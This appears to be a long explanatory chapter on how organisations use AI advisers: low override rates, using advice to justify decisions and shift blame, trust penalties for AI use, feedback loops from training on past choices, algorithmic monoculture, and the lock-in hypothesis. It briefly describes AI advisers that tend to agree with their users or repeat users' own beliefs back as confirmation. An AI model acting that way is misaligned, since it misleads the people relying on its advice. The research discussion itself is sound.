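In 2014 Poland's employment offices began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. A clerk recorded each person's details and answers to a set of questions, and software converted them into points and then a profile. People in the third profile, whose scores placed them furthest from finding work, could get few of the usual services. The software used a fixed points formula, which is much simpler than most modern AI, but like users of an AI adviser, the clerks could change the profile it proposed.

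Clerks rarely changed the profile the system assigned. Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz, who studied the system for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported in 2015 that clerks had done so in 0.58% of cases, or about one in 170. Possible reasons included lack of time, fear of a superior's reaction and a belief that the software was objective. Lack of time makes an override harder and fear of a superior makes it riskier, while an exaggerated belief in the software's objectivity would be a cause of automation bias. The figure alone cannot show how much each contributed.

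Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, specified what data the offices could collect. The Tribunal did not find that clerks had deferred too much to the software. The government abolished the system in 2019.

### What an override rate can show

An override rate of 0.58% would be about right for an adviser that was wrong in 0.58% of cases, so the low rate alone does not prove rubber-stamping. Poland's formula was probably not that accurate, since it reduced people's circumstances to a short list of answers. But to show that clerks deferred too much, researchers would need to know how many of the profiles were wrong and whether the clerks could have recognised them.

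Suppose an adviser chooses between two options in 10,000 cases and is wrong in 200 of them. The table compares four reviewers.

| Reviewer | Override rate | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0% | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Overrides 100 recommendations, all of them wrong | 1% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides 100 recommendations at random | 1% | 2 | 98 | 296 |
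| Overrides 1,000 recommendations, of which 150 are wrong | 10% | 150 | 850 | 900 |

The second and third reviewers have the same override rate, but one leaves almost three times as many errors as the other. The fourth looks the most independent but does the most damage. An employer might therefore make its decisions worse by setting a minimum override rate.

The recorded rate can also miss real disagreement. The crew members who quietly ignored their scheduling system were overriding it, perhaps without leaving a record. A clerk who knows how a formula works might enter a slightly different answer to get the profile they think is right, and the system would record the result as an accepted recommendation. The consultants at the German bank had almost no power to override, so an absence of overrides there would not show what they thought of the recommendations.

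A change in the override rate is more informative than its level, provided that the quality of the advice and the mix of cases stay the same. An employer could stop requiring a written explanation for overrides from a randomly chosen half of its staff. If that half overrode 4% of recommendations and the others 1%, the requirement would probably be deterring overrides. Reviewers who had not seen the recommendations could then judge a sample of the overridden cases from each group. If most of the extra overrides were correct, the requirement was preventing good decisions, and if most were wrong, it was useful.

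## How AI advice is used to justify decisions and shift blame

A manager who accepts every recommendation may be deferring to the software, or may have already decided and wanted support. For example, a director who has already decided to close a branch might ask an AI adviser whether to close it. If the analysis favours closure, the director can attach it to the proposal for the board. The analysis had no effect on the director's choice, but it may make the board more willing to agree, and the director can cite it in their defence if the closure goes badly.

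### Why organisations gather advice they do not use

In *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), Martha Feldman and James March observed that organisations often collect information and ignore it, ask for more before using what they have, or look for it after they have decided. Some of this has ordinary causes. The department that requests a report may not have to pay for it. After a failure, critics find it easier to fault a manager for knowing too little than for collecting too much. Organisations also gather information to watch for surprises, with no particular decision in mind.

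Feldman and March's main argument is that information also works as a signal. Outsiders can rarely judge directly whether a decision was good, so they look at how the manager reached it. Where people value rational choice, a manager who commissions reports and cites figures looks competent and the decision looks legitimate, even if the figures didn't influence it.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan made a similar argument about formal procedures in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt plans, departments and evaluation procedures partly because regulators, investors and the public expect a well-run organisation to have them. A procedure can satisfy these expectations without improving the work, and the organisation may keep it separate from daily work. By the same logic, an employer might buy a hiring tool partly to show that its selection is systematic,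 while its recruiters choose candidates as before.

These are theoretical arguments from long before modern AI, so they cannot show how much AI advice organisations buy just for appearances. Advice that leaves a decision unchanged may still have been useful. A lender that expects to approve a loan and then sees a good credit score has learned something, because a bad score would have stopped the loan. If any result would have kept the branch open, the director's analysis was not just for show. A board can test this by asking the director to write down, before consulting the adviser, what result would change the plan.

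### How an endorsement strengthens an existing practice

Critics of algorithms in government use the terms "technowashing" and "math washing" for presenting a contested choice as an objective result. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) reviews this criticism, including the claim that algorithms give agencies more freedom to pursue practices that would otherwise be controversial.

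A company can use an AI tool to justify a preference it already had. For example, a firm that has always promoted people who work long hours at head office might buy a promotion tool, and its managers might tell the vendor to score availability and visibility to senior staff. The tool would then recommend people from head office. Someone in a regional office could once have asked a manager to defend the preference, but would now have to dispute a score without knowing how the software calculates it. The firm would have a second justification for the practice, but no new evidence that long hours at head office make people better managers.

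An AI adviser's endorsement should count for less the more often the adviser would endorse a bad policy. Suppose a board is 50% confident in a policy, and the adviser endorses 90% of good policies and 30% of bad ones. An endorsement should raise the board's confidence to 75%, which is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3). But if the adviser would also endorse 90% of bad policies, perhaps because it applies the firm's own criteria or tends to agree with its user, the board's confidence should stay at 50%.

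A manager can also keep asking until an adviser agrees. If the manager consults three advisers that each endorse 30% of bad policies, and their errors are independent, a bad policy will get at least one endorsement about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), while a good policy will almost always get one. A board that sees only a favourable answer should then be about 60% confident that the policy is good, but it will be 75% confident if it believes the manager asked only once. Asking a chatbot again takes almost no time or money, so a board needs to see the unfavourable answers too in order to weigh the advice properly.

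### Taking advice when it suits

Managers in one experiment were more willing to use an algorithm's rating of an employee when the rating was high. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes the study, in which Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a hypothetical employee. An algorithm rated the employee's customer relationships, and the managers could use its rating or their own judgement. About 60% used the algorithm's rating when it was high and about 42% when it was low. Their reluctance to use a low rating was associated with concern about damaging their relationship with the employee, not with technical doubts about the algorithm.

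This kind of selection can distort an organisation's records. If the algorithm rated 50 employees high and 50 low, and managers used its ratings at these rates, the files would contain 30 high and 21 low ratings attributed to the algorithm. About 59% of those ratings would be high, although the algorithm had rated only half of the employees high. An auditor would have to look at the 49 unused ratings to see the pattern.

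Managers were no more willing to use a low rating when they could adjust the final score, but use of low ratings rose to 63% when they could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback. The researchers think this helped because managers felt they understood how the algorithm reached its scores. Greater use does not prove greater accuracy, since a manager who can change the weights may also be able to raise a score they dislike. Because the employee was hypothetical, the experiment also cannot show whether managers were wrong to ignore the low rating.

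Some managers also take advice to protect themselves. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2023), in *Managerial advice-taking*, asked 143 managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland to forecast a company's sales of walking aids. Each saw a recommended forecast from either a human marketing expert or a specialised AI. The researchers had deliberately produced it with a method unsuited to rising sales, so managers had good reason to adjust it. More accurate forecasts earned more money, and managers who missed by more than 10% had to write a justification, though some were exempt if they left the recommendation unchanged.

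When the adviser was human, being able to shift blame to the adviser cut managers' average adjustment to the forecast from 5.05% to 2.76%, and the average forecast error rose from 17.0% to 18.4%. When the adviser was an AI, managers who could shift blame adjusted slightly more (5.99%, compared with 5.18%), and the error stayed at 17.0%. Managers seemed willing to shift blame to the human expert but not to the AI, and Aschauer and colleagues suggest that they doubted whether their superiors would hold an AI responsible. Managers who felt more at ease interacting with the AI changed its forecast less, which fits this explanation.

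The evidence is tentative because the contrast between the human and the AI narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), and one of the four groups had only 23 managers. Managers might also react differently to a current chatbot, which can explain and defend its forecast in conversation.

If people valued an AI mainly as something to blame, they would be most willing to give it unpleasant decisions. *Blame the machine?* tested this in 2018 with 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany. Participants imagined running a company's IT department and predicted the future performance of ten software engineers. Half believed the predictions would decide promotions, and half believed they would decide dismissals. Participants could make the predictions themselves or leave them to an algorithm that was about as accurate.

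Only 23% of participants chose the algorithm. The share was 4.4 percentage points higher for dismissals than for promotions, a difference that could easily be chance. Seeing the algorithm make mistakes in ten practice rounds had a clearer effect, lowering its use by about 15 percentage points. Nobody's job was at risk, so participants had less reason to fear blame than a manager would. The study measured whether people wanted to delegate but did not test whether delegating would protect them from blame.

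### Does the adviser reduce the blame?

Advice protects a decision-maker from blame only if other people accept it as an excuse. Ozer and colleagues tested this by having 2,765 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then caused another drunk-driving crash and killed a pedestrian. Depending on the version, the judge decided alone, followed advice to grant probation, or rejected advice to imprison the driver. The advice came from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Respondents rated how much they blamed the judge on a scale from 1 to 10.

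Following the algorithm's advice did not protect the judge from blame. Respondents blamed the judge who followed it slightly more than the judge who decided alone, by 9% of the scale, and the judge who rejected it about 6% more. These two figures did not differ significantly from each other, or from the figures for advice from a probation officer. Respondents did blame the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result.

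These effects were small, and when Ozer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,423 people, they were even smaller and not statistically significant. On average, the algorithm probably did little to raise or lower blame, but responses varied. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, people with the most trust in experts assigned about 33% more blame than people with the least. There was also some evidence that people who blamed the judge for following the algorithm did so because they thought judges should use their own judgement, but the researchers warn that this finding is not robust.

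The results count against the idea that the public punishes officials for overriding an algorithm. Albright's explanation of the Kentucky bail decisions, that judges follow recommendations because they expect to share the blame, could still be right, since judges may expect this even if they are mistaken. They may also worry less about the average citizen than about a newspaper or an election opponent, just as an employee who overrides a recommendation worries mainly about the boss.

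Advice made more difference in an experiment with real money. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice, written by GPT-4 or a person, that recommended one option. Another 633 Americans then judged these choices. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point took three from the person they were judging.

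| Advice before a selfish choice | Points spent on punishment: AI adviser | Points spent on punishment: human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the selfish option | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Recommended the generous option | 6.03 | 6.21 |

People who behaved selfishly without any advice received an average punishment of 5.41 points. Selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and generous advice that the person ignored raised it by about 13%. The punishment did not differ significantly between AI and human advice. In an exploratory comparison, the judges divided responsibility for a selfish choice that followed selfish advice, and gave 36% to an AI adviser and 38% to a human one.

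Leib and colleagues argue that people punish a selfish act less when it seems less deliberate, and that persuasion makes it seem less deliberate. The judge in the drunk-driving story made an honest mistake in a job that requires independent judgement, so advice may have been a weaker excuse. The study designs could also have contributed, because Leib and colleagues showed everyone all the combinations of advice and behaviour, which draws attention to the advice, whereas Ozer and colleagues gave each respondent a single story. Even in the experiment where advice reduced punishment, it did so by only about a fifth.

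### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how blame for a complex system's failure can fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control over it. She called that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, a human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

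One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes. Elish argues that accounts centred on those mistakes can neglect how the automation had left the pilots unprepared to take over.

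A reviewer who approves AI recommendations can be blamed for errors that others had more power to prevent. If a bank wrongly refuses hundreds of loans, the vendor can argue that its software only made recommendations, and the bank can point to the employee who signed each refusal. The people who bought the software and set the employee's daily target may escape attention.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* that people assign more responsibility to someone who works with an AI than to someone who works with a colleague. Across four studies, about 1,800 participants read about a two-member team that handled bank loans and made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The story did not say which member had caused the mistake, and participants divided 100 points of responsibility between the two.

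In the second study, which asked about other people's mistakes, the employee received about 65 points of responsibility when the other team member was an AI and between 51 and 54 when it was a colleague. The first study found the same pattern when participants imagined themselves in the team. They gave themselves 48 points when they worked with an AI and 41 when they worked with a person. The researchers had predicted that participants would take on more responsibility when working with an AI, even though self-interest might have led them to blame it. This seems to be partly because participants saw the AI as less free to choose its actions, a perception that statistically accounted for about 44% of the difference in the second study.

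The finding supports part of Elish's argument, because participants held the person more responsible without any evidence that the person had caused the mistake. But the AI was an equal member of the team rather than an adviser, and the researchers did not preregister the study. On the 100-point scale, any point not given to the AI goes to the person, so the results cannot show that an employee who works with an AI receives more blame in total than one who works alone. In the drunk-driving experiment, where respondents rated each party separately, blaming the algorithm did not reduce the blame placed on the judge.

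Some people blamed for bad AI advice could have checked it, so they are not crumple zones. Leib and colleagues mention lawyers whom courts fined between $1,000 and $15,000 for relying on AI-generated advice. A lawyer can look up a case before citing it, so it is reasonable to hold them responsible for a false citation. It is much less reasonable to blame a clerk who never sees the evidence behind a score, or who has two minutes to review each file.

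### When using AI lowers credibility

AI advice can also make the person who uses it less convincing. In six studies published in *The Leadership Quarterly*, Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker found that supervisors trusted employees less if they had used AI. According to Blizovsky (2026), on the Israeli science site *Hayadan*, five were games in which trusting someone had real financial consequences, and the sixth was a field study of academics who assessed their own students' work.

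*Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an experiment in which supervisors had to decide whether to trust an employee's report. They trusted 68% of employees who had worked without AI but only 24% of those who had used it. The supervisors were not judging the quality of the work, so the gap reflects what they inferred from the use of AI. Some of that distrust may be sensible, because a supervisor who knows nothing else might suspect that an AI user checked the report less carefully.

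An employer's AI policy seems to affect the loss of trust. Blizovsky reports that the loss persisted when the organisation merely permitted AI, but was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the organisation explicitly encouraged it. Tangermann writes that the loss persisted even where employers encouraged AI. Blizovsky's article is probably more reliable because it includes a chart of the policy results credited to Bigman. A smaller loss could still have remained without reaching statistical significance.

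Other research has found a similar penalty outside the supervisor-employee relationship. University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire* summarises 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, in which people lost trust in those who disclosed using AI. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor had graded with AI, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Even people who often used AI themselves reacted this way.

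Supervisors can also lose credibility when they rely heavily on AI to write messages. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* describes a study in which 83% of employees saw supervisors as sincere when their messages were written with little help from AI, compared with 40% to 52% when they were written with a lot. The effect mattered especially for messages such as congratulations, where employees saw heavy AI use as a sign of laziness or lack of care.

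*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) attributes the loss of trust to doubts about whether using AI is legitimate. This fits Meyer and Rowan's theory that a procedure brings legitimacy only if the audience already regards it as a proper way to work. Credit scores have become routine in lending over decades, but many people may still regard a chatbot's help with a report as a shortcut.

Fear of looking dependent on AI can lead people to reject good advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) asked 220 Americans to identify objects in 50 blurred pictures and showed them an AI recommendation after their first answer to each. Everyone had to join a short video call afterwards, but half knew that the caller would review how often they had switched to the AI's answer. That half switched 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy was 2.7 points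 lower. They had no financial reason to care what the caller thought and were unlikely to meet the caller again. An employee has much more reason to worry about looking dependent on AI when their manager decides promotions.

Employees can also use AI advice without telling their employer. USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?* reports that mistrust of the organisation discourages workers from disclosing their AI use. The employer would then not know which decisions an AI had influenced, and so could not check them for a shared error.

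### When AI backing lends authority

AI backing seems to help people most when their organisation has officially adopted the system and their audience sees it as adding evidence rather than replacing someone's work. For example, the recruiters Mayer and colleagues studied relied on an AI's scores when they had to persuade sceptical senior managers. But using AI tends to undermine people when others expect personal effort or judgement from them, as in a supervisor's congratulations or an employee's report.

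The audience's attitude to AI probably also matters. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, in which a third of managers and executives trusted it over their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of employees. An AI-backed proposal may therefore persuade a board more easily than it persuades the staff who have to carry it out. But consulting an AI and trusting its advice is different from trusting a subordinate who has consulted one, and the supervisors in the *Leadership Quarterly* studies were wary of such subordinates.

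AI advice that helps a proposal win approval may not protect the proposer from blame if it fails. A board might approve a branch closure because an AI analysis supported it, then hold the director who proposed it fully responsible when customers leave. To find out how common this is, researchers would need to have the same people judge a proposal before they know its outcome and assign blame after it fails.

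## How advisers trained on past decisions preserve them

A firm can deliberately build a preference into an AI adviser, as with the promotion tool that scored availability at head office. It can also build one in by accident if it trains the adviser on its own past decisions.

Suppose a firm receives 1,000 applications a year from each of two universities, and the applicants are equally good. Last year recruiters interviewed 200 people from the first university and 100 from the second. Developers label the interviewed applicants as positive examples and the others as negative ones, then train a model to predict the label. If the model's only information about applicants is their university, it will score everyone from the first university at 20% and everyone from the second at 10%. If the firm fills its next 300 interviews from the top of this ranking, it will interview nobody from the second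 university. Those decisions then become training data for the next version of the model.

The ranking has turned the old preference, with odds of two to one, into complete exclusion. Real models use many more facts about each applicant, so the effect is rarely this stark, but the loop is the same. Past choices become training labels, the model learns to predict them, its advice shapes new choices, and those choices become new training data.

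*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation by Ensign and colleagues of a feedback loop in policing. Each day, software sends officers to the districts where it predicts the most crime. The officers record the crimes they discover, and the records go back into the software. More officers discover more crime, so the software keeps sending them to the same districts, and the simulated pattern of crime drifts away from the historical one. Ensign and colleagues corrected the drift by reducing a district's chance of further patrols as its discovered crimes entered the data.

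### Predicting a choice or its result

A lender can train a model to predict either which applicants its loan officers would approve or which borrowers would repay. Only a model of repayment can show that the officers have been approving the wrong people.

Many hiring tools predict whom a firm would choose. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) describes two common ways of training software to screen CVs. One is to predict whether a recruiter would interview the applicant. The other is to predict whether the firm would hire the applicant, counting everyone whom recruiters did not interview as a failure. Both methods treat a recruiter's rejection as evidence that the applicant was weak.

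Li and colleagues studied 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their CVs, and the company hired about a tenth of those it interviewed. The researchers built one model that imitated the recruiters and another that predicted who would be hired if interviewed. They then had both models choose among applicants the company had interviewed. Where the models disagreed, the company had hired 5% to 8% of those chosen by the imitation model and 17% to 20% of those chosen by the model that predicted hiring. A vendor that trained its software on these recruiters' choices would have reproduced their poor judgement and applied it to every future applicant.

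Results are a better target, but they can also reflect past preferences. A person is hired only if the interviewers approve, so a model that predicts hiring may reproduce the interviewers' preferences. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and present their study as a test of whether software can better meet the company's own standards. They had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in their training data, too few to build an accurate model of performance.

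### How a wrong estimate survives

A model trained on accurately measured results can still preserve a mistake, because an organisation sees results only for the options it chose. Researchers call such data selective labels. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and an employer never learns how a rejected candidate would have done the job.

Suppose a firm has hired five former musicians as programmers, and two of them succeeded. The firm estimates musicians' success rate at 40%, but the true rate is 60%. If its adviser recommends only people with an estimated chance above 50%, the firm will never hire another musician. Retraining the model every month would not correct the estimate, because the new data would contain no musicians.

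This kind of bad luck is common. When the true success rate is 60%, two or fewer of the first five hires will succeed about 32% of the time. A firm that overrates a group tends to correct its mistake, because it keeps hiring from that group and soon sees the failures. The errors that last are therefore mostly those that underrate people. The adviser's record may still look excellent, because nobody can count the rejected candidates who would have succeeded.

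*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) discusses the same trap using the multi-armed bandit, a standard mathematical problem in which a gambler chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts and sees only what the chosen machine pays. Theorists have proved that a gambler who always plays the machine with the best average so far may abandon the best machine for good after an unlucky start. The proof assumes that the gambler never departs from this rule, but a manager in a real firm might hire a sixth musician because of a personal referral or a shortage of applicants. Hedden and Raghavan note that even a little variety in people's choices can be enough to restore learning.

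### How a bonus for uncertainty breaks the loop

A firm can also try uncertain options on purpose. Li and colleagues use a method called the upper confidence bound, which scores each applicant near the top of the plausible range:

score = estimated chance of success + bonus for uncertainty

With only five musicians in the data, a rough 95% range around the 40% estimate extends up to about 83%. Suppose the firm has also hired 500 people with ordinary backgrounds, of whom 55% succeeded. Their range extends only to about 59%, so the method recommends another musician. If musicians really succeed only 40% of the time, the top of their range will fall below that of ordinary applicants after the firm has hired about 25 musicians in all, and it will stop hiring them. Those 20 extra hires will have produced about three fewer successes than 20 ordinary applicants would have. If the true rate is 60%,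 the firm will have found a better source of programmers than its usual one.

Li and colleagues compared the company's recruiters with a model that used this bonus and one that did not. Both models started with applications from before 2018, then were updated with new results as they worked through applications from January 2018 to April 2019. About 13% of applicants in the later period were Black or Hispanic.

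| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Model without the bonus | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model with the bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models selected people whom the company was much more likely to hire than those the recruiters chose. But the model without the bonus more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, although it was trained on results and regularly updated. The model with the bonus more than doubled that share compared with the recruiters' choices, but its hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the other model's. The bonus applies to any unusual combination of characteristics, including education and work history. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the share selected by the model with the bonus fell to 14%, still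 above the recruiters' figure, and its hiring rate fell only slightly.

The company never used either model. The researchers applied them to old records and had to estimate how rejected applicants would have done from similar applicants who were interviewed. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that were missing from the data. But the company had assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and those chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters noticed little that the data missed.

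The study also does not prove that the model without the bonus underrated Black and Hispanic applicants as a group. Li and colleagues point out that the bonuses shrink as the model learns, so the increase in diversity would last only if the new interviewees turned out to be good enough. They found no reports of firms using this kind of exploration in hiring.

### Narrower learning inside an organisation

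An organisation learns partly because its members do things differently. When three branch managers assess small-business loans in different ways, the bank can compare the results. It loses that comparison if all three follow one model, so it learns less even if no manager loses any skill.

Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022), in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, develop this idea as a theory. They argue that people build up varied routines by dealing with their surroundings, and so learn why a routine works and where it applies. Machine learning relies on statistical patterns, so substituting it for human decisions may leave an organisation with fewer routines and less understanding of them. In their view, this could worsen the "myopia of learning", the tendency of organisations to learn from what is recent and close and neglect the distant and the long term.

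Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues, in *Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning*, studied the question with computer simulations of an organisation's members and its machine-learning systems. They found that machine learning can reduce the need for people to search for new ideas. This need not do harm if the software finds enough good ideas itself, since people can then spend the time on other work. When the simulated people adjusted the systems, the organisation mostly learned better, though under some conditions the adjustments did little good or even some harm. Relying on machine learning could also help in a fast-changing environment, but only with heavy investment in setting up the systems and coordinating them with people. These results suggest that the risk of the narrowing Balasubramanian and colleagues fear depends on how an organisation sets up its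 systems.

*Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the narrowing might happen in panels that decide which new products to develop. Members who judge ideas together for years come to share unspoken criteria for what looks promising, and newcomers learn these by seeing which ideas the panel approves. A new member with different views can still challenge the criteria. An AI adviser trained on the panel's decisions would copy them and apply them to every submission, even though nobody had written them down or agreed to them. The account is a conceptual framework, which the paper does not test.

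De Freitas and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Lane and others in which evaluators received an AI's pass-or-fail recommendations, some with written reasons. The reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendations, especially those to reject, but did not help them tell good recommendations from bad ones. Following the AI's rejections more often is particularly harmful to learning, because a rejected idea produces no sales figures that could show the AI was wrong.

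### When many employers use the same adviser

An applicant whom one firm underrates can apply to another, but if both firms use the same AI adviser, the second may underrate them too. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that monoculture can lower the overall quality of hiring even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own recruiter.

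In an invented example, two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, two suitable and one unsuitable, and the firms choose in random order. Each firm's recruiter ranks the unsuitable candidate first 20% of the time, second 30% and last 50%. A vendor's software ranks that candidate first 10% of the time, second 40% and last 50%, so its first choice is more reliable. Neither method favours one suitable candidate over the other. The two recruiters make mistakes independently, whereas the software gives both firms the same ranking. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring a suitable candidate.

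| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 76% | 74% |
| Firm uses the software | 83% | 75% |

Each firm does better with the software whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Yet each then has a 75% chance of a suitable hire, compared with 76% if both had kept their recruiters. The loss falls on the firm that chooses second. With shared software, it has to take the second name on the list and hires the unsuitable candidate 40% of the time, rather than 28% with a recruiter's independent ranking.

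Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt but that would lower the total quality of their hires. The theorem requires that when two independent rankings have different first choices, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. It also requires that a firm choosing second does better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking. The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, since two firms that share a perfect ranking will hire the two best candidates.

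The loss in the example is only one percentage point. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a later theoretical paper, calculates the most that hiring markets of this kind can lose and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. When every firm simply interviews the top scorers, they all compete for the same few people. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) show that results can improve greatly if firms respond strategically to a shared score.

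Hedden and Raghavan also reject the common claim that monoculture must shut more people out of work. If the number of jobs stays the same, so does the number of people without one, although different people may be left out. They are more concerned about the failure to explore. They prove that, over a long enough period, decision-makers who share one record and always choose the option with the best average will fail to identify the better of two options more often than separate groups with their own records. Each group has its own chance of avoiding an unlucky start.

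Their proof allows everyone to choose the same option, but employers cannot all hire the same person, so some firms that share a ranking end up trying lower-ranked candidates. In simulations that included this limit, separate advisers still did better than one shared adviser of similar quality. But a shared adviser that pooled all the information held by the separate ones made the best choices. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such pooling is always practical, since the shared adviser may have to repeat the work of every adviser it replaces.

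*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides rare evidence from real employers. It uses data on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened between 2018 and 2022 by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in the pymetrics database. The model therefore favoured applicants who played the games like current staff.

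Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for rejection from all four. If the recommendations had been independent across positions, at the average rejection rate of 42%, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for rejection from all ten, again more than chance would predict. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Bommasani and colleagues analysed the results and found that, by contrast, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was about what chance would produce.

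Some applicants whom pymetrics rejected everywhere may have been unsuitable for all the jobs, and the study did not measure how well anyone would have done the work. Applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, so one poor performance could also count against them with several employers, even if the models differed. The data still show that applying elsewhere is a weaker safeguard against one adviser's mistake when the other employers use the same vendor.

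A shared adviser can also change a firm's practices. Endacott and Leonardi argue in *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism* that tools trained on data from many organisations recommend what suits the average user. A firm that adopts such a tool may lose its own habits, good and bad, and become more like its competitors. Whether an adviser preserves a firm's past practices or replaces them with the industry average therefore depends partly on whose records its developers used.

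### The lock-in hypothesis

Advice can preserve beliefs as well as choices. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that language models and their users could lock each other into false beliefs. The model learns what users think and repeats it to them. Users treat its answer as independent confirmation, become more confident, and pass that confidence back to the model. They are counting their own evidence twice, like the loan officer who treated an AI's reading of the same payslip as new evidence.

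In their mathematical version, many users and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. The users make their own observations but talk only to the AI, which combines their beliefs and reports the result back. Trust is a number, where 1 means giving someone else's belief as much weight as one's own and 0 means ignoring it. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will never settle on the truth if:

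number of users × the AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

With 100 users and trust of 0.2 in both directions, the product of the three numbers is 4, and the group becomes increasingly confident in a wrong answer. With trust of 0.05, the product is 0.25, and everyone eventually reaches the truth. The result depends on the users never realising that the AI has learned from them. The AI in the model also has no evidence of its own, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and independent sources of knowledge would counteract lock-in.

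They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. Another copy played an expert that formed its views by summarising theirs, without their knowledge. Over many rounds of consultation, the opinions converged and became more confident. In one run, two opposing camps had come to share a single narrow view after 200 rounds. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert, so the result shows how lock-in could happen but is not evidence of how people behave.

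Their real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The variety of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicts. But a new version may also attract different users or different tasks, and in some cases variety increased over time. The evidence concerns chatbot users in general, so it only suggests what might happen in a company whose staff consult an assistant trained on their own reports.

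### Are models harder to change than habits?

Two researchers at Kozminski University disagreed in 2026 about whether AI makes organisations worse at questioning themselves. In *The Optimization Trap*, Jemielniak argues that it does, because good decisions require people to ask whether they are pursuing the right target, and precise answers from software discourage them from asking. He also thinks a score is harder to dispute than a manager's reasons. One of his examples is American healthcare software that chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

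Przegalinska, in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, replies that Jemielniak compares AI with an ideal organisation instead of a real one. Organisations suppressed awkward questions long before AI, as NASA did before the Challenger space shuttle disaster. She argues that the healthcare case calls for a better target and stronger audits, and that people can examine and challenge a formal system in ways they cannot with a manager's private judgement.

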